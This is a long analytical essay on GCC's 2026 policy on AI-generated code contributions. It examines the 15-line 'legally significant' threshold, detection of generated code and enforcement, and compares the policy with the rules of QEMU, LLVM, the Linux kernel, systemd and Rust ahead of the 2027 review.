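The 8-line fix is the simplest case for GNU's 15-line figure, but a maintainer still has some discretion. The function that Google copied from Oracle was only nine lines long, so a maintainer who considers copyright directly could regard an inventive 8-line fix as legally significant. A maintainer can also refuse the fix without deciding that question, because GCC never obliges maintainers to accept generated code.

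The rename shows how much the policy relies on GNU's guide. At 300 lines, it is 20 times the usual limit, but repeating one replacement is no more creative when a model does it than when a person does. The reviewer's main worry should be that the model changed something else. She can check by making the same replacement with an ordinary search-and-replace tool and comparing the results.

Whether GCC will accept the 80-line function depends largely on how the developer rewrote it. If she reworked the generated version line by line, GCC will decline the result however much she improved it. If she threw it away and started again from the bug, she may have written an independent fix. The two patches could look very similar, so the maintainer would have to ask her how she wrote hers.

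### Do small generated patches add up?

If maintainers add up a person's patches, as they should under GNU's guide, a developer who submits three generated fixes of seven lines each will exceed the limit with the third, which brings her total to 21. Rudra assumes that GCC's policy works the same way, but the policy doesn't include such a rule.

The best argument for adding up the fixes is that "legally significant" is GNU's term and GNU has always counted this way. GCC didn't redefine the phrase, so a developer who looked it up in the guide would conclude that the third fix was too much. Adding up the fixes also limits how much generated code one person can contribute. Otherwise, she could send a hundred seven-line fixes, and GCC would have 700 lines of LLM output without any fix reaching the threshold.

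But GNU's reason for counting this way doesn't apply well to generated code. GNU counts this way because somebody who has signed nothing might own part of a program. A developer who submits a model's output unchanged probably doesn't own any of it, so 21 lines don't give her a larger claim than seven. If the concern is ownerless code, the total for the whole project matters, and it makes no difference whether three fixes come from one person or three. The chance of copied code also grows with the number of generated patches, whoever sends them.

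Adding up a contributor's changes would also be harsher in GCC than elsewhere in GNU. An Emacs contributor who passes the limit signs papers and carries on. GCC has no papers that would make a large LLM contribution acceptable, and GNU's count never resets. A regular GCC developer would therefore be limited to around 15 generated lines for life, outside the test suite, and might reach that limit in her first week.

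GCC's records also don't make it easy to count generated lines. Searching GCC's history for Assisted-by tags, much as GNU maintainers look for "(tiny change)" marks, would return whole commits, some of which mix generated lines with human-written ones.

On balance, it is more sensible for maintainers to judge unrelated fixes one at a time, but they should still treat a large change that somebody has split up as one contribution. A 42-line generated function split into six seven-line patches is still effectively one contribution, because none of the patches would do anything without the others. Maintainers who think somebody is sending too many small generated fixes can stop accepting them.

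### The announcement and the review

David Edelsohn announced the policy on GCC's main mailing list in a message with the subject "GCC AI Policy Announcement". GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026), an index of senders and subject lines, lists 13 replies from seven people, all sent by 30 July. Richard Biener wrote four of them, Jonathan Wakely three and Sam James two. Andrew Teylu, Arthur Cohen, Joseph Myers and Claudio Bantaloukas each wrote one.

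Wakely, James and Cohen were members of the working group, so the people who had prepared the policy wrote nearly half of the replies. The group had four members in April, and according to *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*, James, Cohen, Joel Sherrill and Robin Dapp had since joined.

The policy addressed points that two of the people who replied had raised earlier. GCC now requires the Assisted-by line that Biener asked for in April. He had also hoped to finish GCC's long-neglected transitions with an LLM, but the policy allows this only if the changes are so repetitive that they don't count as legally significant. The clause on personal use answers Myers's question about translation.

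The thread was fairly short for a decision of this kind. A discussion the same month about how GCC's source code should represent data types ran to 21 messages. GCC's developers had been arguing publicly about LLMs since March, which may be why fewer of them had something new to say in July.

At the end of the policy, GCC says it expects the policy to evolve with the community, or when the GNU Project updates its own position, and sets a deadline: "At the latest the policy will be reviewed at the start of 2027." According to the Russian report, the committee also expects to revise the policy as the tools develop and the legal status of generated code becomes clearer.

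The clause commits GCC to a review, but not to any change in the rules. It doesn't specify who will carry out the review or what evidence they should consider. The policy has no expiry date, so if the committee reaches no decision in early 2027, GCC will go on declining legally significant LLM contributions.

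## Objections to a copyright threshold as the dividing line, and the replies

Within two days of the announcement, programmers were arguing about GCC's policy in the comments on LWN and on Slashdot, a technology news site. Much of the argument was about whether GCC could enforce the policy. A more basic question is whether a threshold meant for copyright paperwork can separate acceptable generated code from unacceptable code at all.

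### A threshold for authors, applied to code without one

GNU maintainers use the threshold to decide when a contributor's rights are large enough to be worth securing. They can assume those rights exist because a person wrote the patch. According to lechynte.srht.site, GCC reused the threshold because the legal question is the same, namely whether a patch has a human author who can hold copyright. But the number of lines can't answer that question, because a person and a model can write patches of the same length.

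If "legally significant" means large and original enough for copyright to matter, and a model's output has no copyright, then 500 lines of pure output are legally insignificant and the policy lets maintainers accept them. GCC obviously doesn't mean this. The policy makes sense only if maintainers ask whether the patch would be significant if a person had written it. They can do that without knowing any law about AI, but they would be assessing rights that may not exist, and it is far from clear that the result reflects the risks GCC faces.

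One worry is that nobody owns the generated code. In a Slashdot discussion of Borisov's article, a user called gweihir warned that the GPL could "go out the window" if too much of a program came from models. Two others, allo and Junta, answered that a GPL program can include public-domain code without losing its licence, and that generated code would be no different. If a model writes a 40-line function for one of GCC's optimisers, a company can copy those lines freely. But the function calls other GCC functions and works on GCC's data structures, so it does nothing by itself. If the company also copies the surrounding code, it has to follow the GPL.

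Their answer is right about small pieces of code but weaker for large ones that would be useful elsewhere. If a model wrote a self-contained 5,000-line library for GCC, a company could copy it and ignore the licence. Some limit on size is therefore sensible, but 15 lines is far lower than necessary to prevent this. The threshold also does little to limit the total amount of generated code. Ten thousand generated fixes of ten lines each would put 100,000 ownerless lines into GCC. They would be too scattered for anyone to exploit, though the FSF might have to identify them before it could register the copyright and sue.

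Junta added that companies wouldn't argue in court that a whole program loses its copyright because some of its code is generated, since their own products contain so much generated code. That is probably true, but a company could make the narrower claim that the particular lines it took had no author.

A length limit helps more with copied code. A copied passage of 200 lines is much more likely to contain original expression than one of five lines, and it takes more work to replace. GCC's limit on the length of generated patches also limits the length of any copied passages in them.

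The limit doesn't make copying rare, however, because many short patches can contain as much generated code as one long one. A short copy can also infringe, as Google's nine lines of Java did. A developer who commented on GCC's policy described a contributor who said he had used AI to generate support for a device from its documentation. The developer recognised the code as a verbatim copy from another GPL project. This is one person's recollection, and the model may have looked the project up, but the same kind of copying could happen in a short patch.

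A Slashdot user called stripes pointed out that GCC is more exposed to copyright claims than a maker of closed software, because anyone can search GCC's source code for passages that resemble their own. Intel, for example, could compare it with the code of its own compiler. Public source code also makes copied passages easier to find and remove, though usually after GCC has distributed them.

Some developers think the danger is too small to need a special rule. On the mailing list of GHC, a Haskell compiler, Andreas (2026) thought a licence violation was more likely to come from a person carelessly copying another project's code than from an LLM. Andreas suggested adding at most one line to GHC's policy, making contributors responsible for the licence compatibility of generated code. If Andreas is right, GCC's threshold addresses the less likely source of violations. But as Wakely pointed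 out in April, people who copy code by hand know that they did it, so they can obey a rule against copying, whereas someone who unknowingly submits code that a model copied can't.

Another Slashdot user, Nurgled, suggested that policies like GCC's mainly serve to shift liability. If a contributor ignored the rule and a copyright owner later complained, GCC could blame the contributor. This would give GCC limited protection, because distributing a copy can be infringement even if the distributor has a policy against it. GCC would still have to remove the code, although evidence of good faith might reduce the damages. GCC would also have little basis for blaming the contributor if the copy was nine lines long and a maintainer had accepted it as legally insignificant.

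The threshold fits the problem of uncertain origin surprisingly well. A developer knows no more about where three generated lines came from than she would about 300. But GCC can waive the DCO sign-off for small patches, and the AI policy allows generated code up to the same size, so nobody has to vouch for the origin of code this short. Larger generated patches would need a sign-off that she can't easily give, and GCC declines them.

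The match isn't perfect, because GCC also accepts long generated tests, which may still need a sign-off.

A project can also combine length with a test of content. DebOps, which automates the administration of Debian servers, requires a label on any commit that an LLM substantially generated. A commit qualifies if the model wrote more than ten of the added lines, or even one line of "logically significant content", such as a conditional or a configuration value. This test covers the short, inventive patch that GNU's line count misses. If a compiler project used it to refuse code, however, it would exclude most generated bug fixes, because fixing a compiler so often means changing a condition.

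### Does the rule punish honesty?

In an LWN exchange about enforcement, recounted by lechynte.srht.site, the commenter quotemstr wrote that "unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty". On Slashdot, Local ID10T predicted that contributors would either lie or stop contributing.

They are right that the policy gives developers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose two developers each have a model write a good 60-line fix. One adds the Assisted-by tag, and GCC declines her patch. The other leaves out the tag, and GCC accepts his patch if the reviewer notices nothing. "Punish" is a strong word for the first developer's treatment, since she loses a patch but not her standing, and the policy tells people to treat her kindly. But the second developer loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Even before GCC had a rule, Albert kept quiet about his use of AI because he feared rejection.

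An LWN commenter called dskoll replied that people who deliberately break rules eventually slip up. They have to answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story consistent for years, which is hard in a community that depends on reputation. This is a good argument about people who don't understand what they submit, but it is weaker for a developer who has studied the generated code thoroughly. He can truthfully answer every question about how the code works, and would have to lie only if somebody asked who wrote it.

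Maintainers disagree about whether they can recognise AI-generated patches. alx.manpages, who maintains a collection of manual pages and has enforced a rule against AI contributions, finds AI easy to recognise in non-trivial patches from people who aren't regular contributors. He says these patches too often contain a fundamental mistake two lines away from a perfect version of the same thing. When he confronted the contributors, they admitted using AI. Some rewrote their patches by hand and others left.

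By contrast, bluca, a developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, said that a competent programmer using a model at the level of Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 produces work that is "simply indistinguishable" from anyone else's. bluca also said that systemd had dropped its AI label as pointless.

Both alx.manpages and bluca are generalising from the cases they see. Suppose 20 newcomers send alx.manpages generated code, and eight do it badly enough for him to notice. If he asks those eight and they all admit it, his record of spotting generated code looks perfect, even though he missed the other 12. A developer in bluca's position hears about the successes instead, because skilled people have no reason to hide their use of AI in a project that allows it. He may see a careless contributor's generated patch as just a bad patch.

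The two accounts are also compatible, since alx.manpages was talking about contributors he didn't know and bluca about competent programmers. GCC gets patches from both. Its reviewers will probably catch many of the careless contributors, whose patches they would have refused anyway.

Slashdot readers disagreed about how to recognize AI-generated code. One reader, stripes, had noticed that it tends to repeat the same steps in several places instead of putting them in a function. Another thought that very well-structured code with pedantically correct comments was a more reliable sign.

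### How well software detects generated code

Programs that detect generated code are no better than people at telling whether code was generated. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) uses about two million samples of code, including the output of 77 models, to test a range of detectors. In one test, the researchers trained the detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in C++, Java and Python, then had them classify other kinds of code as human or machine-written. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave the two categories equal weight, random guessing scored 0.46 over the whole test.

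| Code the detectors had to sort | Average score |
|---|---|
| Puzzle solutions in the languages used for training | 0.63 |
| Puzzle solutions in other languages | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software in the languages used for training | 0.20 |
| Research code and general software in other languages | 0.21 |

The third row comes closest to GCC, which is mostly C++ but isn't a collection of puzzle solutions. The detectors did worse than chance there because what they had learned about puzzles misled them. The researchers hadn't tried to build the best possible detector, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they asked it to reason about each sample. It scored 0.62 on a small part of the whole test, which is still much too low to justify accusing anyone.

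In this test, every sample that all the detectors got wrong was human code labelled as machine-written, which is the most worrying result for a volunteer project. The researchers looked at these samples and found nothing machine-like about them.

A separate test had four categories: human code, machine code, human code that a model had rewritten or completed, and machine code designed to look human. The best detector recognised 77% of the human samples and misclassified only 3% of the ordinary machine samples as human. If a model wrote ten of every 100 patches on a mailing list, a detector with those error rates would flag nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 21 of the 90 that people had written, so about two in three accusations would be false.

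The benchmark also leaves out model-written code that a human has changed, which GCC needs to recognise and which its words "derived from" are meant to cover. The benchmark's mixed samples contain human code that a model had changed. It also doesn't include the models bluca was talking about, since its OpenAI samples come from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for ordinary text and found that they worked poorly on code, though combining several improved the results. Even a much better detector would only give a GCC maintainer a reason to ask the contributor about the code, and the maintainer would still have to rely on the contributor's honesty.

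GCC has long had rules like this. When someone on Slashdot asked how a project could recognise good AI code, Junta compared the problem to code that a contributor has taken from an employer without permission. Projects can't detect that either, but they still forbid it because most people follow the rule and a written rule lets maintainers act quickly in obvious cases. The comparison is fair, though most programmers already consider stealing an employer's code wrong, while many of them now use AI every day.

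Maintainers elsewhere mostly act on behaviour they can see, so they can close a bad patch without proving who wrote it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 AI policies from well-known open-source projects and counts 188 measures against "AI slop", poor work produced in bulk with AI. Almost half of the measures involved aggressively closing pull requests (proposed changes), and another fifth were bans on users.

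GCC would lose some information if contributors hid their use of models. If someone discovered that a popular model reproduces part of an incompatibly licensed library, GCC's maintainers could search the project's history for Assisted-by tags and check those commits first. The search would miss a hidden 60-line fix, which is the sort of patch they would want to check. If GCC accepted large generated patches with a label, the maintainers would have better records but also more generated code to worry about.

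### What a line count leaves out

On LWN, wtarreau, who works on the network software HAProxy, was less concerned with copyright than with who would answer bug reports about generated code in three years. He described submissions from accounts with random names and disposable email addresses, whose owners send a report and disappear. GCC's threshold is based on a patch's length, so a 14-line generated patch from such an account falls under it, while a 100-line one from an established contributor such as Albert doesn't.

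GCC's requirement that people understand their patches and answer questions about them helps during review, but it can't ensure that anyone will still be around in 2029. People who submit human-written patches sometimes disappear too.

Code may be harder to maintain if nobody ever had a reason for writing it as it is. One Slashdot user had watched a colleague use AI to write a program and then to fix it. Each fix tended to break something that had worked, because the new code no longer handled a special case that the old code had. Another user replied that people do the same thing. The first agreed but thought a junior programmer would remember the special case next time. The story is relevant to GCC because compilers are full of special cases, but it concerns a colleague who relied too much on AI, so it doesn't show that every use of AI causes this problem.

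The usual defence is that the threshold was not meant to measure quality. Another Slashdot user wrote that GCC is banning code with unclear ownership, not "AI slop". Testing and review are meant to keep out bad code, and they work the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. Similarly, according to lechynte.srht.site, a project needs no AI policy to reject an incompetent patch.

A reader of Borisov's article, allo, gave a further reason for keeping copyright separate from code quality. If a project bans AI because the code is bad, its case weakens each time the models improve, but a project that cites copyright can keep its rule until the courts settle the matter. This is a good reason to be open about copyright as the motive. It also means that better models alone shouldn't change GCC's rule.

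Defenders of the threshold can also say that a small patch is easier to check, which is true of any single patch. A reviewer can think about each of 14 lines, which nobody does for 1,400. But the effort of a review doesn't shrink in proportion to the patch. wtarreau found that reviewing an AI-produced fix can take almost as long as writing one, because the reviewer has to understand it fully before taking responsibility for it. A developer with a coding agent might produce 20 fixes of 14 lines in a morning, each short enough for GCC to consider, and a reviewer would then have 20 separate problems to understand.

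GCC's only protection against this is that maintainers may say no. Hora and colleagues found that some projects limit the volume directly, with policies that cap the number of pull requests or restrict newcomers. The LLVM proposal *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* has a section on "extractive" changes, roughly those that take more of the reviewers' effort than they are worth. It also covers bug reports, design proposals and comments on other people's patches, all of which can waste a maintainer's time without adding any code to the compiler. GCC's threshold does not address those, although the policy does ask people to think about generated bug reports before sending them.

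The threshold also does not protect GCC against sabotage. Several commenters feared generated code in a compiler because a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into every program it builds. The fear is sensible, but someone planting a back door would not add an Assisted-by tag and might need only a few lines of code.

### What GCC turns away

GCC still lets a model find a bug, explain it and write the test, so it mainly rejects substantial fixes written by a model. If a model has already produced a working 60-line fix, the developer has to put it aside, preferably unread, and write her own. That may take her an afternoon instead of the model's ten minutes, but GCC gets 60 lines from somebody who knows where they came from.

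Many programmers now routinely use AI to write code. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that in early 2026 close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents. Of the policies they examined, 83.3% allow or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. A compiler developer who uses an agent everywhere else can therefore either change habits for GCC or contribute to another project, most obviously LLVM.

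After the announcement, at least one programmer said he would stop contributing and would not submit patches he had developed with AI's help. The patches add Linux system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, to GCC as built-in functions. He had begun the work years ago but lost it when his laptop fell on the floor, and AI helped him restart it and get further than before. He also said he wasn't sure GCC would have accepted the patches, because its maintainers hadn't seemed convinced when he first raised the idea, so it is unclear whether the policy kept the feature out of GCC.

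Decisions like his are the harm to watch for. If the argument on lechynte.srht.site is right, the policy mostly affects "the honest middle" and will disproportionately discourage capable developers who tell the truth about using AI. Incompetent patches would fail anyway, and good ones from people who hide their use of AI get in.

One Slashdot user doubted that GCC needs the extra work, considering it largely complete and stability more important than speed. Another would leave "in a heartbeat" for a compiler whose programs ran 5% faster. The first underestimates the remaining work, since GCC still has bugs to fix and new processors and language versions to support. The second points to the eventual sign of serious harm to GCC, which would be LLVM starting to improve noticeably faster. The people predicting this have so far offered no measurements.

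The harm from refusing a model's help depends largely on whether GCC lacks people to write fixes or people to review them. The harm is serious if writers are scarce, but if reviewers are, more patches would mainly make the queue longer. GCC advises contributors to send a reminder after two weeks without an answer, which suggests that reviewers are short of time, so the rule probably does less harm than its critics assume.

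But that calculation treats all generated patches as equally tiring to review. An expert who has already reviewed and tested a patch, as Albert did, saves the reviewer much of the work, but the threshold excludes that expert's large generated fixes too.

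## Other projects' rules and the choices before GCC's review in early 2027

Some free software projects would reject an expert's large generated fix, as GCC does, and others would review it like any other patch. If a developer had a model write an 80-line fix for a compiler's optimiser, GCC would decline it because it is too long, even if she understood every line, had run all the tests and disclosed that a model wrote the code. Most other projects decide on different grounds, and GCC could adopt any of their rules when it reviews its policy.

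### Refusing all generated code

The emulator QEMU declines any contribution that its developers believe includes or derives from AI-generated content. QEMU's *Code provenance* explains why, which GCC's policy does not. To sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a contributor has to understand the copyright and licence status of the code, and that status is unsettled for a model's output. Maintainers refuse a patch if the use of AI is "known or suspected", so they would refuse the 80-line fix on suspicion alone, even if its author hadn't disclosed using AI. Contributors can propose exceptions, but QEMU had listed none by late August 2026.

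Servo, a browser engine, bans content from language models "or other probabilistic tools". That would cover the small models that complete lines in a code editor, whereas GCC's wording is unclear about them. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such bans, listed 22 projects in November, including the programming language Zig.

A total ban avoids arguments about which changes are significant or how to add them up, but it also excludes harmless changes. In September 2025, *docs/code-provenance* proposed letting QEMU accept AI output with "limited creative content", such as mechanical transformations. Bonzini, who had discussed the FSF's copyright policy in 2007, made a broader proposal in *docs/devel* in May 2026 (Bonzini, 2026). It would have allowed mechanical changes, documentation, tests and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting their tests. Anything larger would have needed a maintainer's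 agreement beforehand.

This is close to what GCC adopted two months later. Bonzini took many of his reasons from his colleague Kevin Wolf. He noted that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. But a community of volunteers has no company lawyers to defend it, he argued, and even a baseless dispute would distract the volunteers for a long time. He therefore wanted generated code only where QEMU could easily remove it and little else would come to depend on it.

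Peter Maydell agreed with the reasoning but not with letting individual maintainers approve larger changes. He argued that a maintainer can take on extra reviewing for herself, but copied code would be a problem for the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. Albert had argued much the same about GCC. GCC's policy mostly avoids Maydell's objection, because its maintainers can refuse a short generated fix but can't waive the limit for a long one.

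QEMU had not adopted the proposal by late August, and Open Source Says No found the ban still in place on 12 October.

QEMU bans generated patches but allows language models in bug reports, and its developers still receive a lot of generated material. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) described a sharp rise in reports from about March. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words without making clear whether the bug mattered. Bennée suggested that people who automate bug-finding should also propose a fix, since a patch is often easier to follow than pages of description. Under QEMU's rule, they would have to write that fix without the model. GCC also allows generated bug reports if people consider them properly before sending them, so tightening its limit on patches would not prevent a similar rise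 in reports.

At least one project has abandoned a total ban. In November, Libreboot, which makes free software for starting a computer, replaced its ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated contributions and allowing exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

### Separating creative code from mechanical code

Guix's developers considered a rule based on creativity, but the proposal did not pass. According to lechynte.srht.site, the draft would have barred creative AI output but allowed mechanical conversions, package metadata and the kinds of changes that Guix's own updating and formatting tools make.

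Such a rule follows copyright law more closely than a line count does. It would allow a 300-line rename but exclude an inventive nine-line function. It also directly addresses the risk of copying, because copyright protects only original expression and a mechanical change contains little of it. The 80-line fix would probably be excluded, since its author or her model had to choose how to structure it.

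The drawback is that maintainers would have to judge creativity, the sort of legal question a line count lets them avoid. They would agree that a rename isn't creative and that a new optimisation is, but many bug fixes fall in between. The rule would also permit AI models mainly for changes that a conventional tool could often make. In his proposal, Bonzini told contributors to prefer such a tool if they knew how to use one, because its results are predictable.

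### Making a person answer for the code

LLVM would let the 80-line fix go to review. Its policy as of January 2026 allows contributors to use any tool as long as they read and check the output before asking anyone else to. They must be able to answer questions about the output and must label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated content. They may not use AI on bugs set aside for beginners, because those bugs are meant to teach people the code.

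This is roughly what Albert wanted from GCC. LLVM also deals with reviewers' time more directly than a line count can. Its "golden rule" is that a patch should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Maintainers who think a patch fails that test can send a standard reply asking for further justification, and moderators can lock the discussion if the author doesn't improve the patch.

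LLVM's rules on copyright are less satisfactory. Contributors must ensure that their work contains no copied material, but the developer with the 80-line fix can't check that any better for LLVM than for GCC. Contributors must also have the right to submit the code, which LLVM says typically means that they, their employer or their collaborators own it. If a model wrote all 80 lines, perhaps nobody owns them. GCC would give up more than LLVM by accepting such code under the same rule, because LLVM's licence already lets companies use its code in closed products.

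Rust, a programming language with its own compiler, adopted a policy at about the same time as GCC. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explained on 5 August that five Rust teams had approved it and that it covers only the project's main repository. Her reasons concerned contributors and reviewers rather than copyright. A polished patch no longer suggests that somebody put effort into it and might stay to do more. Reviewers were already short of time, with 1,281 proposed changes open, and some contributors were pasting reviewers' questions into a model and pasting back its answers.

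Nelson mentioned newcomers whose first contribution was a risky change to the compiler's optimisations, a problem GCC's reviewers would recognise. These reasons alone don't settle what should happen to the 80-line fix. Its author understands the code and can discuss it, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the approach is good. Nelson considers that decision a large part of reviewing, and it takes just as long however quickly the code arrived.

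GCC could also learn from how Rust wrote its policy. Rust's developers never agreed about AI in general, so they wrote rules for one repository and made them easier to change than to adopt. GCC has a date for its review but no stated procedure for changing the policy.

### How Linux and systemd gave up their labels

GCC's Assisted-by tag resembles the one the Linux kernel introduced earlier in 2026, but kernel developers argued over how to record AI use and have since decided they don't want the tag in their commits. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all generated code, take responsibility for it and sign it off. These requirements would let the 80-line fix go to review.

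Kernel developers were at first asked to name the model and its version in the tag. In July Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and was of almost no use to developers. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, relayed the proposal and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. In the thread *Documentation*, Greg Kroah-Hartman opposed dropping the tag, saying it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

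He did not prevail. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the kernel project will remove the requirement, but maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Contributors are to explain this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches and does not become part of the project's history. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported that the change had been made, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) called it a proposal. Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes banning AI coding tools.

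American authors own the copyright in what they write whether or not they register it, and the kernel mailing list's archives will still contain the cover letters. LPAR therefore goes too far in arguing that the kernel will now be unable to claim copyright in the United States because nobody will know which parts to disclose as generated. But matching old emails to lines of code is much harder than searching a project's history for a tag. This matters to GCC because the FSF might need records of which code was generated before it could sue.

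The systemd project came closest to having no special rule. In March 2026 its instructions for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, required contributors to credit the model in a "Co-developed-by" line. By July systemd had reversed this and forbidden any credit that might suggest a model owned part of the work. Brauner, who had persuaded systemd to adopt the new policy, quoted it to kernel developers. Maiolino (2026), in *coding-assistants*, called it "very reasonable".

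Under its current rules, systemd treats AI like sed or awk, which are tools for editing text automatically. Contributors should have done all the thinking and planning before they use a model for the "grunt work". If the developer worked out how to fix the optimiser and had the model type the 80 lines, systemd would review them. She would have broken the rule if she gave the model a bug report and only afterwards worked out why its answer was right. Contributors who can't show that they understand their code may lose the maintainers' trust and eventually be excluded.

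That rule is hard to check, because a finished patch doesn't show whether the understanding came before or after the code. Kubernetes, which manages software running on many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but, like the kernel's new plan, keeps that information out of the commits.

The differences are easier to see with two more patches from the same developer, an 8-line AI-generated fix and a 60-line AI-generated test. She understands and has tested both.

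| Rule | 80-line fix | 8-line fix | 60-line test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Declines it | A maintainer may accept it | A maintainer may accept it |
| QEMU and Servo | Decline it | Decline it | Decline it |
| Bonzini's proposal for QEMU | Needs a maintainer's agreement first | A maintainer may accept it | A maintainer may accept it |
| Guix's failed proposal | Probably refuses it | Depends on how creative it is | Depends on how creative it is |
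| LLVM | Reviews it, with a label | Reviews it | Reviews it, with a label |
| Linux kernel | Reviews it, with disclosure | Reviews it, with disclosure | Reviews it, with disclosure |
| systemd | Reviews it if she planned it first | Reviews it if she planned it first | Reviews it if she planned it first |

Only GCC's policy and Bonzini's proposal make acceptance depend on length. Bonzini used length as a rough measure of how hard code would be to remove, while GCC took its measure from GNU's rules for copyright papers.

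### The evidence from GCC's first months

The review will come only about five months after GCC adopted the policy. GCC's developers can count the Assisted-by tags in the project's history and the patches that maintainers declined in the gcc-patches archive. But a rise in tagged commits could mean that people are using models more, or only that they now admit it, as Albert did in April. Few refusals could mean that contributors follow the rule or that they hide their use of models. Neither count would include a developer who wrote a good 60-line fix with a model but didn't send it after reading the policy.

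It would therefore be worth running a short anonymous survey to find out how many contributors had rewritten a fix by hand, kept one back or left out the tag. The answers wouldn't be fully reliable, but GCC's archives don't contain this information.

GCC's developers had a chance to discuss the policy in person at the GNU Tools Cauldron, the annual meeting for people who work on GNU's compilers and related tools, held at Charles University in Prague from 2 to 4 October. GNU Tools Weekly (2026) also listed a session on these tools at a Linux conference in Prague on 7 October. It is unclear whether AI contributions were on the agenda at either event.

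GNU's own position is also unclear. GCC expects to revise its policy if the GNU Project updates its position. The known signs of an update date from the spring, when Stallman wrote to GNU developers about AI policies and Emacs was waiting for a common rule. A GNU-wide ban would force GCC to withdraw its exceptions or depart openly from GNU, as it did over copyright assignment in 2021. If GNU allowed generated code, GCC could relax its rule more easily, but contributors would still have to sign a certificate about code whose origin they don't know.

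The FSF has a separate interest as GCC's main copyright holder. It could tell GCC whether an assignment covers a partly AI-generated patch, and what records it would need to register the copyright. Those answers would help the review whatever GNU decides about AI in general.

### Keeping, moving or replacing the threshold

If GCC keeps the threshold, it should at least define it. GCC could add one sentence to confirm GNU's figure of about 15 lines and another to specify whether the limit applies to the generated lines or to the whole contribution.

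Raising the limit to 100 lines would admit the 80-line fix. GCC would then need its own limit, because nobody could plausibly describe 80 lines of new optimiser code as legally insignificant in GNU's sense. Longer patches could also contain longer copied passages. A contributor with no copyright assignment would have to sign off the 80 lines, so GCC would have to decide what that signature means for code from a model. Otherwise, contributors might certify something they don't know to be true.

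Lowering the limit to spelling and formatting corrections, as elfutils proposed, would exclude short copied functions like the nine lines in *Oracle v. Google*. But GCC would also lose small fixes that are easy to review, and people who already hide their use of models would keep hiding it. The gain seems modest unless GCC finds that short generated patches are causing real problems.

Replacing the threshold with LLVM's rule would do the most for experts who use models carefully. It would also expose GCC to the risk of copying that Wakely refused to accept in April. GCC would need a reason to think that risk is smaller than he feared, such as a study that searched for near copies in patches written by current tools.

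Bonzini's test of how easily code can be removed is a more cautious replacement. Under it, GCC might accept an 80-line fix that affects one processor but decline one of the same length in an optimiser that serves every language. Maintainers are better at judging what depends on a piece of code than whether it is original. In April, Eric Botcazou similarly suggested that generated changes should stay local. The danger is that isolated code often has few people looking after it. In QEMU, Bennée found that nearly half of the open confidential bug reports concerned undermaintained areas, where nobody was likely to look at them.

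Before committing to this, GCC's Steering Committee could allow a limited number of larger generated fixes, all labelled, in parts of the compiler that have an active maintainer, and then compare their bugs and review times with those of ordinary patches. If the committee set the terms, that would address Maydell's objection to individual maintainers deciding how much legal risk the whole project takes.

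### Counting, tests and labels

Bonzini's wording applied the 20-line limit to each bug fix, not to a person's total contributions, and excluded accompanying tests. GCC could count the same way with its own limit, and add that maintainers should treat a change split into parts as one change.

GCC could extend its exception for tests to documentation, but Maydell's objections to this in QEMU are persuasive, even though a bad paragraph is as easy to delete as a bad test. Compiling and testing can catch mistakes in code, but only a human reader can catch a mistake in a manual. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and a model that writes it from the code can record only what the code does, including its bugs. Maydell was happy for people to use a model to translate or correct their own writing, which GCC already allows.

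The case for making the exception slightly stricter is stronger. A regression test checks that an old bug hasn't returned, and Bonzini would have required contributors to confirm that a generated one fails without the fix and passes for the right reason. Contributors can do most of this by running the test on the compiler with and without the fix, which GCC's testing routine already involves. GCC should also say whether the exception covers the scripts that run the tests.

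The tag would be more useful if it showed what the model had done. Ryabitsev's version for the kernel and Bonzini's "AI-used-for" line both do this in a word or two, so a reviewer could see, for example, that a person wrote the fix and a model wrote the test. GCC has good reason to keep this information in its commits, even though the kernel is moving it elsewhere, because a tag helps only if somebody can find it years later. GCC could follow Bonzini in not requiring a tag for ordinary autocomplete, but only if it also decides that such completions don't count as generated content.

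### One rule for the GNU tools

GCC's remaining choice is whether to agree on a common rule with Binutils, the GNU C Library (glibc) and the GNU debugger, GDB. Many developers work on more than one of these projects, and the projects share some code. For example, GCC maintains libiberty, a library of small utility functions that Binutils and GDB also use. GCC's maintainers may accept a 60-line generated test for libiberty, while Binutils refuses generated tests in its own package.

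A common rule would spare contributors from learning several versions of "legally significant", and O'Donell has wanted one for some time. But copied code in glibc could affect many more distributors than copied code in one of GCC's optimisers, because every program that uses glibc in the normal way runs some of its code, whereas most of GCC's code stays in the compiler. The projects could share definitions, labels and a way of counting, and still set different limits.
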